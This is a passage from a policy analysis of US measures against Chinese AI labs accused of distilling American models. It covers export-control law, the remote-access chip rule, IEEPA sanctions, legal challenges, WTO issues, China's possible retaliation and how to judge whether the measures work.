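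The choice of legal theory matters most for the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, because its sanctions require trade-secret theft. If a court decided that a model's answers were not trade secrets, proof of computer fraud would not be enough for sanctions under the Act. The Entity List doesn't require theft or any other crime, and the President could base a new IEEPA order on the fraudulent accounts. H.R. 8283 also has its own definition of an attack.

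The Institute for Law & AI warns that if every breach of terms counted as theft, the concept would have no limit. American AI companies could then be accused of theft too, because they trained on web pages whose owners may have forbidden it. Just Security replies that the accused labs used fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, and that the government has a security interest whether or not American companies behaved well. That reply supports listing the labs on security grounds, but it doesn't show that an answer Claude gave to a customer is a trade secret.

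### How the November rule attaches to the chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the government to control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items". It also covers certain activities of US persons that GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, describes as high-risk, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction. Neither power obviously covers a Malaysian company that rents computing time to a Chinese games studio, because the chips do not move, the company is not American, and the studio is not building weapons.

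BIS therefore wrote the November rule so that the licence requirement applies to chip shipments. When a Taiwanese server maker wants to ship chips to a data centre in Japan, BIS can refuse a licence because of what the buyer will do with them, as it has long done with equipment that might help a nuclear or missile programme. The Chinese customer matters only because it makes the shipment risky. On this reading, BIS does not regulate the rental at all, which is probably why it could issue the rule without waiting for Congress.

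This argument is strong for new shipments but weaker for chips already in place. An operator that switches its chips from serving local hospitals to serving a Beijing lab could object that no transfer has taken place, since it is still the end user and runs a data centre as before. The EAR describe an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and a remote customer uses the chip but never receives it. BIS would reply that the change in use counts as a transfer even if the end user stays the same.

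Its argument is weakest for an operator that served the lab before 19 November and continues to do so, because nobody ships anything and neither the use nor the user changes. BIS can use its ordinary power over the next shipment to restrict such an operator's future purchases, as it has threatened. Fining the operator merely for continuing the service would require a broader reading of the 2018 Act.

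### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce this power directly by adding remote access to the list of activities covered by the 2018 Act, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. Its definition covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The access can be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

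The bill would cover two kinds of access that the November rule does not. Everything located in the United States is subject to the EAR, so BIS could require a licence before a Chinese lab rented chips in Texas. The bill's wording is also broad enough to cover many kinds of software. A closed model is software on a server, so BIS might use the new power to require a licence for access to Claude, despite its earlier opinions on hosted programs.

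Before any of this took effect, BIS would have to write regulations specifying the items, the customers and the policy for reviewing applications. The Senate version gives some idea of its sponsors' concerns by mentioning the training of AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. An earlier version from 2024 also covered quantum computers.

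The bill has wide support. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version. In March it was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, where its 2024 predecessor stalled. The remote-access clause that McGuire described could become law first, as part of the annual defence bill.

Dave McCormick, a Republican senator and a sponsor of the bill, argued for it by saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on American chips remotely. Opponents of the November rule can quote him, but courts give little weight to what a legislator says years later about an earlier law, and McCormick was speaking about remote access itself, not the shipment of chips. His remark would weaken BIS's position more if the agency tried to penalise a service that involved no transfer.

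### The dispute over earlier rentals

Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier data-centre deployments "significant but contestable". The dispute can arise because descriptions of the existing licence requirement differ by a preposition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule says the requirement covers chips exported "for" companies headquartered in the restricted countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the requirement dating from November 2023 covers chips exported *to* such companies.

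Suppose a Singapore company bought 3,000 chips in 2025 and installed them in Johor because a Chinese lab had promised to rent them all. The seller arguably needed a licence if the requirement covered chips sent "for" a Chinese company. It did not need one if the requirement covered only chips sent to a Chinese company, because the Singapore company bought and kept them.

BIS has some support for a stricter view. In May 2025 it warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers with military-intelligence or weapons purposes. Its old opinions on cloud computing were answers to particular companies, and Latham & Watkins stress that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. But the warning concerned a narrow group of end uses, and most commercial rentals would fall outside it. BIS also calls the November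 measure a "new control" and a "logical extension" of existing ones, which suggests that the law did not already require it.

The operators also have another argument against penalties. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the regulator had not given them fair notice that it would punish their conduct. BIS had maintained since 2009 that supplying computing power was not an export. A company that relied on that position would have a good defence, unless it knew that the chips were going somewhere else or that its customer was working for the Chinese military.

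Ordinary operators may still face legal risk because the EAR's General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to use, service, finance or sell an item if they know that an earlier transaction involving it was unlawful. If BIS were right about the Johor shipment, running the chips today could be a separate violation. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice", according to Mondaq (2026). It also pointed companies towards voluntary disclosure of past violations.

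The AI Diffusion Rule left a similar problem, because it remained formally in effect for 18 months after BIS said it would not enforce it. GAO concluded that the press release announcing this was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had arguably relied on the announcement, but that the government has five years to bring a case. The government could therefore bring a case until June 2030 over a shipment made without a licence in June 2025. A prosecution would be surprising, since the government had publicly told companies to disregard the rule, but lenders and buyers have to consider the possibility.

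### Using IEEPA to stop model services

IEEPA, the sanctions statute, can apply even when no item moves. Under it, the President can forbid Americans to deal in property in which a foreign person has an interest, and the Treasury counts services and contracts as property. A close precedent is the Treasury's June 2024 ban on Americans supplying people in Russia with cloud services for business-management and design software.

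An order against selling Claude to a named lab would have to overcome an exception in IEEPA. The President may not use the act to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium. Congress added the exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to protect books, films, news and similar material. A lab could argue that a model's reply is also covered because it is text sent over the internet.

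Two court decisions about TikTok support the lab. After Donald Trump used IEEPA against the app in 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because the app carried videos and other informational material between countries. The judges were not persuaded that the government was regulating only the business transactions behind the service.

The Treasury's regulations, however, limit the exception to material that is "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place, so it covers a published novel but not a report written to order for a sanctioned customer. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted this distinction and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had supplied planning software to Iranian companies. A reply from Claude is more like the commissioned report, since it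 doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. The government therefore has the better argument, particularly for a service that writes and tests software. But after *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so another court could decide that the Treasury has defined the exception too narrowly.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. The Act authorises the President to regulate, block and prohibit transactions, and the majority found no power to tax in those words. The ruling matters less here than its prominence suggests, because cutting off a lab's access to American services is a prohibition, which the Act explicitly covers. The government could not, however, use IEEPA to tax Anthropic or its customers on sales to China.

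The decision could still help someone who challenges a very ambitious order. Three of the justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear authority from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. An order that made every American AI company verify all its foreign users would be easier to attack on this ground than one that stopped DeepSeek from buying American model services, which would be a fairly conventional sanction.

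Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by passing a specific statute. It did so with TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld that law against a free-speech challenge in January 2025.

### What a listed company can contest

The remedies differ sharply between measures that look similar from outside.

| Measure | Where the company can begin | Can a court review the agency's reasoning? |
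|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A written petition to the committee that listed it | Generally not |
| Treasury property freeze | A petition to the Treasury, or a lawsuit | Yes, but with great deference |
| Pentagon's Section 1260H list | A request to the Pentagon, or a lawsuit | Yes, but with deference |
| Fine for breaking export rules | An administrative hearing | Yes |

Congress excluded decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. The same exclusion let BIS issue the November rule without first asking for comments. A listed company can petition for removal and argue that BIS was wrong. The committee's decision is final, and the company cannot appeal it within the department.

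A company can still claim in court that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its legal powers. To succeed, it must show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority and violated a clear, mandatory prohibition in the statute, that Congress has not ruled out all review, and that no other procedure is available. *Out of Control*, a critical article about US controls on foreign-made goods, describes this as the most viable claim but still unlikely to succeed.

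The leading case is *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had listed a textile company in Xinjiang over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that the 2018 Act allowed listings only for security threats such as weapons and terrorism. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, partly because a clause lets the Secretary take other action necessary to carry out the Act. *Out of Control* criticises this reading because it leaves the power almost unlimited. But if forced labour can justify a listing, a court is unlikely to reject one for large-scale distillation, especially since the government describes distillation as a security threat.

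Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, is often cited as proof that a company can win in court. In January 2021 the Pentagon put it on a list of alleged Chinese military companies, a predecessor of the Section 1260H list. The designation would have forced American investors to sell their Xiaomi shares. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. In March a federal judge found this evidence inadequate and blocked the designation, and the Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list two months later.

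The case is a poor guide to the Entity List, because the judge was applying a law from which Congress exempted BIS. It is more relevant to attempts to put DeepSeek on the Pentagon's list, but in 2025 a federal judge upheld that list's inclusion of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and the drone maker DJI. The Pentagon had gathered fuller evidence by then, and the judge accepted a broad view of what counts as a tie to the Chinese military.

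A foreign lab needs a connection with the United States to bring a constitutional claim. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the country cannot claim due process, the right to fair procedures before the government takes away liberty or property. That probably excludes a lab whose staff and assets are all in China. Alibaba has a better chance of bringing a claim because it runs cloud data centres in the United States.

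In 2012, the President ordered a Chinese-owned firm to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same appeals court held that the firm was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its property. A lab facing a freeze on its American assets could demand the same. A company on the Entity List would find this harder, because it loses the chance to buy goods but keeps what it already owns.

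The proposed public list of distillers would raise this problem too. Maldonado warns that designations based on secret evidence invite due-process complaints at home and legal challenges abroad. H.R. 8283 would create the list outside the 2018 Act, so the Act's exemption might not apply unless Congress extended it. An accused lab might then find it easier to contest its listing, which carries no penalty, than a resulting Entity List designation.

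Data-centre operators may be better placed than labs to test the November rule. If BIS fined a Malaysian operator for moving chips to a Chinese customer without a licence, the operator could ask a court to decide whether this counted as a transfer. But it would first have to risk the fine and its future supply of chips, so most operators will probably settle.

### Foreign territory and trade law

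International law usually lets a country regulate conduct abroad when its own citizens are involved, when the conduct has a substantial effect at home, or when foreigners threaten its security. The United States relies mainly on the last of these grounds, the protective principle, when it controls goods that foreigners make and sell outside its territory.

*Out of Control* accepts that justification for weapons and other sensitive goods but not for everything made with American technology. Its main example is Seagate, an Irish-incorporated disk drive maker that used machines in Singapore to make ordinary drives and sold drives to Huawei, which was on the Entity List. Neither the drives nor the machines needed a licence to go to Singapore, but the machines were a product of controlled American technology, so selling the drives to Huawei broke US rules. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million,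 and because it settled, no court ruled on whether US law could reach such sales.

The remote-access rule is easier to defend by the article's standard, because it covers a defined class of powerful chips, sets a minimum amount of computing and exempts recommendation systems. It is harder to defend when applied to a games studio or a drug company, whose only connection with the alleged threat is the location of its head office. A conduct test would answer that objection better, because the government could point to something the company had done.

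American courts also presume that Congress does not intend to break international law unless it says so clearly. A challenger could cite this presumption alongside the 2018 Act's instruction to limit controls imposed without allies to specific security and foreign-policy interests. But the Act expressly applies to foreign persons, and *Changji Esquel* suggests that judges will interpret the powers it grants broadly. Agreement with other chip-producing countries would weaken the objection more than any redrafting.

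Governments could also argue that the restrictions break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The WTO's agreement on goods, the GATT, generally bans export restrictions other than taxes and requires members to treat one another equally. A licence requirement for five named countries seems to conflict with both rules. The WTO's separate agreement on services could apply to the rentals.

The United States would rely on the WTO's security exception. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, such as trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or an emergency in international relations. American officials maintain that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit. It left countries wide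 freedom to define their security interests, but held that they must use the exception in good faith and may not simply relabel trade interests as security interests.

Advanced chips have clear military uses, so the United States would start with a stronger case than it had for its steel tariffs. In 2022 a panel rejected the US security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no international emergency serious enough to justify them. Opponents of the chip rule would point to signs of commercial motive. American-owned data centres in Malaysia are exempt from the five-country licence while local competitors need it, and Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths. There is an enforcement reason for exempting American owners, but the suspension is harder to explain because a government would not normally trade away a measure it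 considered essential to security.

China began a WTO case over American chip controls in December 2022, but even if it won, the ruling might have no effect. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which can no longer hear cases, so a country that loses before a panel can suspend the decision indefinitely by appealing. The International Court of Justice could not hear a complaint about sovereignty without American consent. Private companies cannot enforce WTO rules in American courts either, because Congress barred such suits when it adopted the rules.

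A foreign government that objects to the rule is therefore more likely to respond with its own measures, and China already has laws for countering foreign sanctions. Washington's threat to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion could lead those countries to retaliate too. After *Learning Resources*, the President could not carry out that threat through IEEPA tariffs. He would have to ban the imports outright or use a different trade statute, such as the one that allows national-security tariffs after an investigation.

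## Dealing with China's response

Fear of Chinese retaliation has already held up one restriction on a lab accused of distillation. In 2025 the End-User Review Committee, which decides who goes on the Entity List, approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The Commerce Department did not publish their entries, and a listing has no effect until it is published.

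Reuters reported on 16 June 2026 that the US was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek (*Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, carried by the Miami Herald). Its sources said the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS, had been trying to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for the same reason.

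### The withheld listing

The committee's findings on DeepSeek are not public. In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Distillation was probably not the main reason for the committee's vote, which came before Anthropic and OpenAI made their February 2026 accusations. If so, DeepSeek could stop distilling American models and still be a candidate for the list.

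Of the Chinese companies that the committee had cleared for listing, at least 75 work on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others had allegedly supplied Russian drones that Poland recovered in September 2025. Officials had identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but Commerce did not list those either.

As of June 2026, BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS called this the longest gap in more than a decade and said it was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

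Their criticism applies more to the obscure companies than to DeepSeek. American exporters already know who DeepSeek is and need a licence to sell it advanced chips. But they may never have heard of a small drone supplier, and the Entity List may be their only warning. One of Reuters' sources made the same point. Commerce could have published the lesser-known names and withheld DeepSeek's, although Beijing objects to the list in general and might have retaliated anyway.

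The episode also shows a weakness in H.R. 8283, the House bill on distillation, which relies on a compulsory committee vote. The committee had already voted to list DeepSeek, but Commerce did not act. Congress would probably also need to set a deadline for publishing listings.

BIS has since become somewhat less cautious. On 23 November it listed seven companies, including Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Bot Mutiny does not name DeepSeek among them, and no separate announcement about DeepSeek had surfaced by early December.

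The Pentagon was bolder even in June. About a week before the Reuters story, it added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmakers BYD and NIO to its list of Chinese military companies, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. That list restricts a company's supplies much less than the blacklisting considered for DeepSeek would. In the same article, Professor Hu Qimu called the delay over DeepSeek "a positive signal" for relations between the two countries.

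### Beijing's position

Chinese officials argue that distillation is normal, that the accusations are false, and that the United States uses national security as an excuse to hold Chinese industry back.

In Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' output could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct was theft, but made no concrete commitments (AsiaOne carried the story). That offer means little while American law leaves open whether distillation is theft. Washington might get further by asking Beijing to act against resellers of fraudulent accounts, because that request does not depend on whether model output counts as intellectual property.

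Beijing also has an economic reason to defend distillation. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages companies to use it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents contain no instruction to distil American models, and a factory could just as well run a small model distilled from one of Alibaba's.

The second argument came in response to the White House's April memorandum. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry. A blanket denial is hard to reconcile with published papers in which Chinese researchers describe training models on OpenAI's output. The denial is more defensible as a reply to the charge that distillation explains most of China's progress.

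The complaint about national security covers almost every US measure. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson making the complaint on 4 June, days after BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' purchases abroad. The Foreign Ministry repeated it on 17 June about the Entity List. The complaint is strongest against the remote-access rule, which applies regardless of what a company has done.

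Beijing responded to that rule on 17 November, the day after BIS released it. The Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also asked for a return to consultation.

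The ministry did not name a countermeasure, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes. The rule took effect two days later, and no Chinese measure aimed specifically at it was publicly known by early December. Beijing may be waiting to see how many licences BIS grants, or whether the final rule is softer.

### What China can do

| Means | Precedent | Connection with AI or chips | Result |
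|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for rare earths | Controls of April and October 2025 | The October controls followed a US change to the Entity List | Both governments suspended some controls |
| Bans on other minerals | Gallium, germanium and antimony, December 2024 | Announced the day after new US chip controls | The US kept its controls, and China later suspended the ban |
| Lists of foreign organisations | The research firm TechInsights, October 2025 | It had taken apart and analysed Huawei's chips | Chinese organisations had to stop dealing with it |
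| Investigations of US firms | Micron, 2023, and Nvidia, 2024 | Direct | Micron lost some Chinese customers |
| Limits on foreign chips | Official discouragement of Nvidia's H20, 2025 | Direct | Nvidia lost sales, and Chinese labs had fewer chips |
| Blocking rules | Commerce Ministry rules of 2021 | Well suited to the remote-access rule | Unused in their first four years |

None of these precedents was a response to an accusation of distillation.

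**Rare earth metals** go into the magnets in cars, weapons and chipmaking machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes how the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe.

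The October controls resembled American chip controls more closely. A product made outside China would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, or $10 worth in a $10,000 machine. Beijing also planned to review exports for making advanced chips case by case. It announced the controls ten days after BIS extended the Entity List through the Affiliates Rule. Within weeks, both governments had agreed to suspend their measures for a year.

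This is the best evidence that Chinese retaliation can change a US export control, although the deal also covered tariffs, fentanyl and soybeans, so the rare earth restrictions may not fully explain the change. Such restrictions also become less effective with use, because shortages encourage other countries to open mines and refineries. But those take years to open, and a car factory without magnets can stop within weeks.

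**Lists and investigations.** China used several of its newer powers on 5 August 2026 in response to US measures on forced labour, drones and telecommunications equipment. According to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026), China tightened controls on drone parts going to the United States and barred anyone in China from dealing with seven American organisations. It also opened its first national-security investigation into foreign trade, covering printers and copiers that run foreign software. China could investigate imported servers in the same way.

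One of the seven organisations was Altana Technologies, whose software helps companies check their supply chains for links to Xinjiang. In December 2023 China had also sanctioned Kharon, which documents how listed Chinese companies set up new subsidiaries. Data-centre operators will need this kind of research to find out who owns their customers. Research firms that Beijing punishes may lose access to Chinese company records and the staff who can read them.

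Investigations of chip companies have been more useful to Beijing as something to give up in negotiations. In 2023 Chinese regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. They opened an antitrust case against Nvidia in December 2024, a week after new US chip controls. According to the White House, China agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of the 2025 truce.

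China's 2021 blocking rules apply when a foreign law improperly stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. The ministry can then forbid compliance with that law, and a Chinese company harmed by someone else's compliance can sue for damages in a Chinese court. The remote-access rule fits these criteria well, since it restricts what a Malaysian operator may rent to a Chinese customer. In its November statement, the ministry complained of interference in "normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

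If a Singapore operator with a subsidiary in Shanghai kept Alibaba as a large customer without a licence, BIS could cut off its supply of chips. If it ended the contract, Alibaba might sue it in China. But the threat of a lawsuit means little to an operator with no assets or business in China, and it might also drive away companies that still rent to Chinese labs.

**Foreign chips and models.** In 2025 Chinese officials urged companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, which Washington had just allowed back on sale, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October. This hurt Nvidia and helped Chinese chipmakers, but it also left Chinese labs with fewer advanced chips, which is the aim of US export controls. A ban on American models would be an even stranger form of retaliation, because stopping Chinese labs from querying Claude would enforce Anthropic's own terms.

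Chinese limits on rare earth exports are the serious threat because they hurt American carmakers and arms manufacturers, not Chinese labs. Chinese mineral exporters also lose sales, but those losses are small compared with the damage to their customers.

### The truce and the summits

Trump and Xi agreed on the truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. The United States lowered tariffs, and China paused its newest rare-earth controls, resumed soybean purchases and promised to act against fentanyl ingredients. In September 2026 they extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The suspensions in the original deal, including that of the Affiliates Rule, were due to end in November 2026 and may have been extended with the truce.

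US measures did not stop during this period, as the dates around each meeting show.

| Meeting | US measures around that time |
|---|---|
| South Korea, October 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule and stops adding to the Entity List |
| Beijing, May 2026 | White House memorandum on distillation three weeks before; BIS guidance on chip purchases on 31 May |
| Washington, September 2026 | Security agencies accuse six Chinese companies on 8 September |
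| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule takes effect the same day; seven Entity List additions four days later |

In April Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Associated Press that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before his visit to Beijing. That was a fair prediction about penalties. Officials publicly accused DeepSeek two weeks before Xi came to Washington, but they did not restrict its supplies.

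The November rule is harder to attribute to summit diplomacy, since officials could easily have waited a week. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis, connects the tougher line with Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month (he returned on 23 November). The scandal drew attention to how Chinese companies obtained Nvidia's chips. Domestic pressure can evidently outweigh the desire for a quiet summit.

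The meetings produced modest agreements on AI. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) covers the main one from September. After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the summit brought no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over AI chips as open.

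China has kept only some of its promises under the truce. By November it was on course to buy the soybeans it had pledged for 2026, but it had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, and rare-earth shipments were far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." The US has so far received a partial supply of rare earths in return for its restraint, and Beijing can reduce that supply again.

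Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The truce expires on 10 January, public comments on the remote-access rule close on 19 January, and existing data centres need their licences by 17 February. Beijing could therefore ask for a higher threshold or generous licensing in return for extending the truce again, before BIS has read all the comments.

### Listing at once or warning first

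Luck and Kurland want BIS to resume regular listings. Just Security recommends that it list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the first of several steps. The argument for acting quickly is that a lab keeps whatever it has already learned from Claude, so a penalty two years later comes too late to protect that model.

The main objection is that the United States would risk a large loss for a small gain. A listing would cut a lab off from H200-class chips and ordinary American equipment, and China could respond by slowing magnet shipments to Detroit carmakers. But the size of that risk is uncertain. Beijing did not visibly respond to the remote-access rule with new mineral controls, although the rule does more damage to Chinese labs than three listings would. Beijing may have been saving its response for the January negotiations.

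Warning labs before restricting their access has fewer drawbacks than restricting it immediately. IAPS wants the White House to announce which powers it intends to use, so that labs know the consequences of further distillation. The administration has issued warnings all year without giving a date or a definite penalty. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba began on 22 April, the day before the White House memorandum, and continued for six weeks after it.

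The DeepSeek affair makes such warnings less convincing. If Commerce will not publish a listing that its own committee has approved, a lab may reasonably doubt that it will publish the next one. A warning would be more convincing if BIS had the listing ready and privately told the lab what it must do by a set deadline. The deadline would have to be short, because the lab could use the time to buy equipment and collect more data.

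In a useful precedent from 2015, the threat of US sanctions probably helped to secure a Chinese promise on hacking, but the promise did not last long. Before Xi's state visit that September, the Obama administration let it be known that it was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking of American companies. Xi then agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, though it dated the start of the fall to 2014. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

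### Trading restrictions for commitments

The administration already bargains with export controls, as the truce shows. Just Security supports a limited form of such bargaining, in which the President could postpone or lift sanctions on a lab if its conduct changed. Beijing's call for consultation suggests it would at least discuss a deal, presumably on its own terms.

Beijing could more plausibly promise to close the proxy services that sell fraudulent accounts than to end distillation altogether. A promise to end distillation would be unrealistic, because Chinese industrial policy encourages the technique and American companies use it too. Closing the proxy services would also be easier to verify, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would see whether those networks shrank. In return, BIS might delay a listing or approve some licences for rented computing.

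John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, would object to the second part of that bargain. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he says America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale" to China. Kurland objects more broadly that a control officials trade for soybeans stops protecting anyone and invites Beijing to create new shortages whenever it wants another control removed.

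A narrower bargain would avoid part of this problem. Washington could ease its distillation penalties only in return for Chinese action against distillation, and keep rare earths and farm goods out of the deal. But Beijing has little reason to leave rare earths out, because they are its best source of leverage.

A deal would also need the labs to cooperate, since the US security agencies did not accuse Beijing of directing the campaigns. Beijing has ample power over its companies, but it would have to use that power against some of its most successful AI developers for the benefit of their American competitors.

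Any penalty would also affect American businesses. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that it had based its latest product on an open model from Moonshot. The administration is considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Before threatening a full block on Moonshot, officials would want to know how many products it might disrupt, and those disclosures would show them.

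### Acting with allies

Congress stated in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that controls work best when several countries adopt them. China would find it harder to punish ten countries than one, and allies could question resellers and inspect data centres on their own territory.

Allied governments have acted against DeepSeek mainly over privacy and security. Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices soon afterwards. These measures restrict who uses DeepSeek's models but don't address how it trains them. No ally has prominently penalised a lab for distillation.

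The September advisory on distillation also came from three American agencies alone, whereas agencies from 13 countries signed a warning about Chinese state hackers in August 2025. Washington may not have asked its allies to join the distillation advisory, or the allies may have wanted more evidence.

Cooperation on chipmaking equipment shows how long an agreement can take. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022. Japan's matching controls took effect the following July and the Netherlands' in September, and Chinese factories stocked up in the meantime. A lab could collect a great deal of training data during a similar eleven-month delay.

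China can also retaliate against US allies. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of basic chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November, less than two months after issuing it.

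Most allies have less at stake in this dispute than the United States. Few have a leading AI company whose models Chinese labs want to copy, and many of their businesses benefit from cheap Chinese open-weight models. They would be more likely to help stop fraudulent accounts and chip smuggling, which already break their own laws, than to punish a lab for training on Claude's answers.

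## Judging whether the restrictions work

By early December 2026 the remote-access rule had been in force for less than three weeks, so it is too early to measure its effects. There is slightly more evidence about the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI tightened during the autumn. Supporters of the restrictions also have several goals, and a measure can achieve one without advancing the others.

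### The aims and how to measure them

The bills in Congress are meant to deter distillation. Deterrence works when a lab decides that distilling isn't worth the trouble, so the right measure is the number of attempts, including those that fail. By that measure, 2026 went badly. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February and more than 23 million in September (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). It reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges for Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI together (The News International, 2026, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*). Some of the increase may come from better detection.

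The remote-access rule doesn't help here, since it ignores a lab's conduct, and by making chips scarcer it could even encourage distillation.

A second aim is to slow the progress of the best Chinese models. The most useful measure is the lag, the number of months between an American model reaching a certain level on a set of tests and a Chinese model matching it. DeepSeek's researchers put the present lag at three to six months, while the British government assessment that IAPS cites puts it at about eight for open-weight models. Differences between methods could hide a change of two or three months, so whoever measures the lag should use one method throughout.

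It is harder to measure whether the restrictions keep military users away from American computing power, because those users hide. Procurement records offer some evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace Nvidia chips that probably reached China despite the controls, some through universities.

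The November rule does little to stop military laboratories from adapting published models. A laboratory might need a few dozen chips to adapt one to read satellite photographs, and the rule allows about 750 H100s without a licence.

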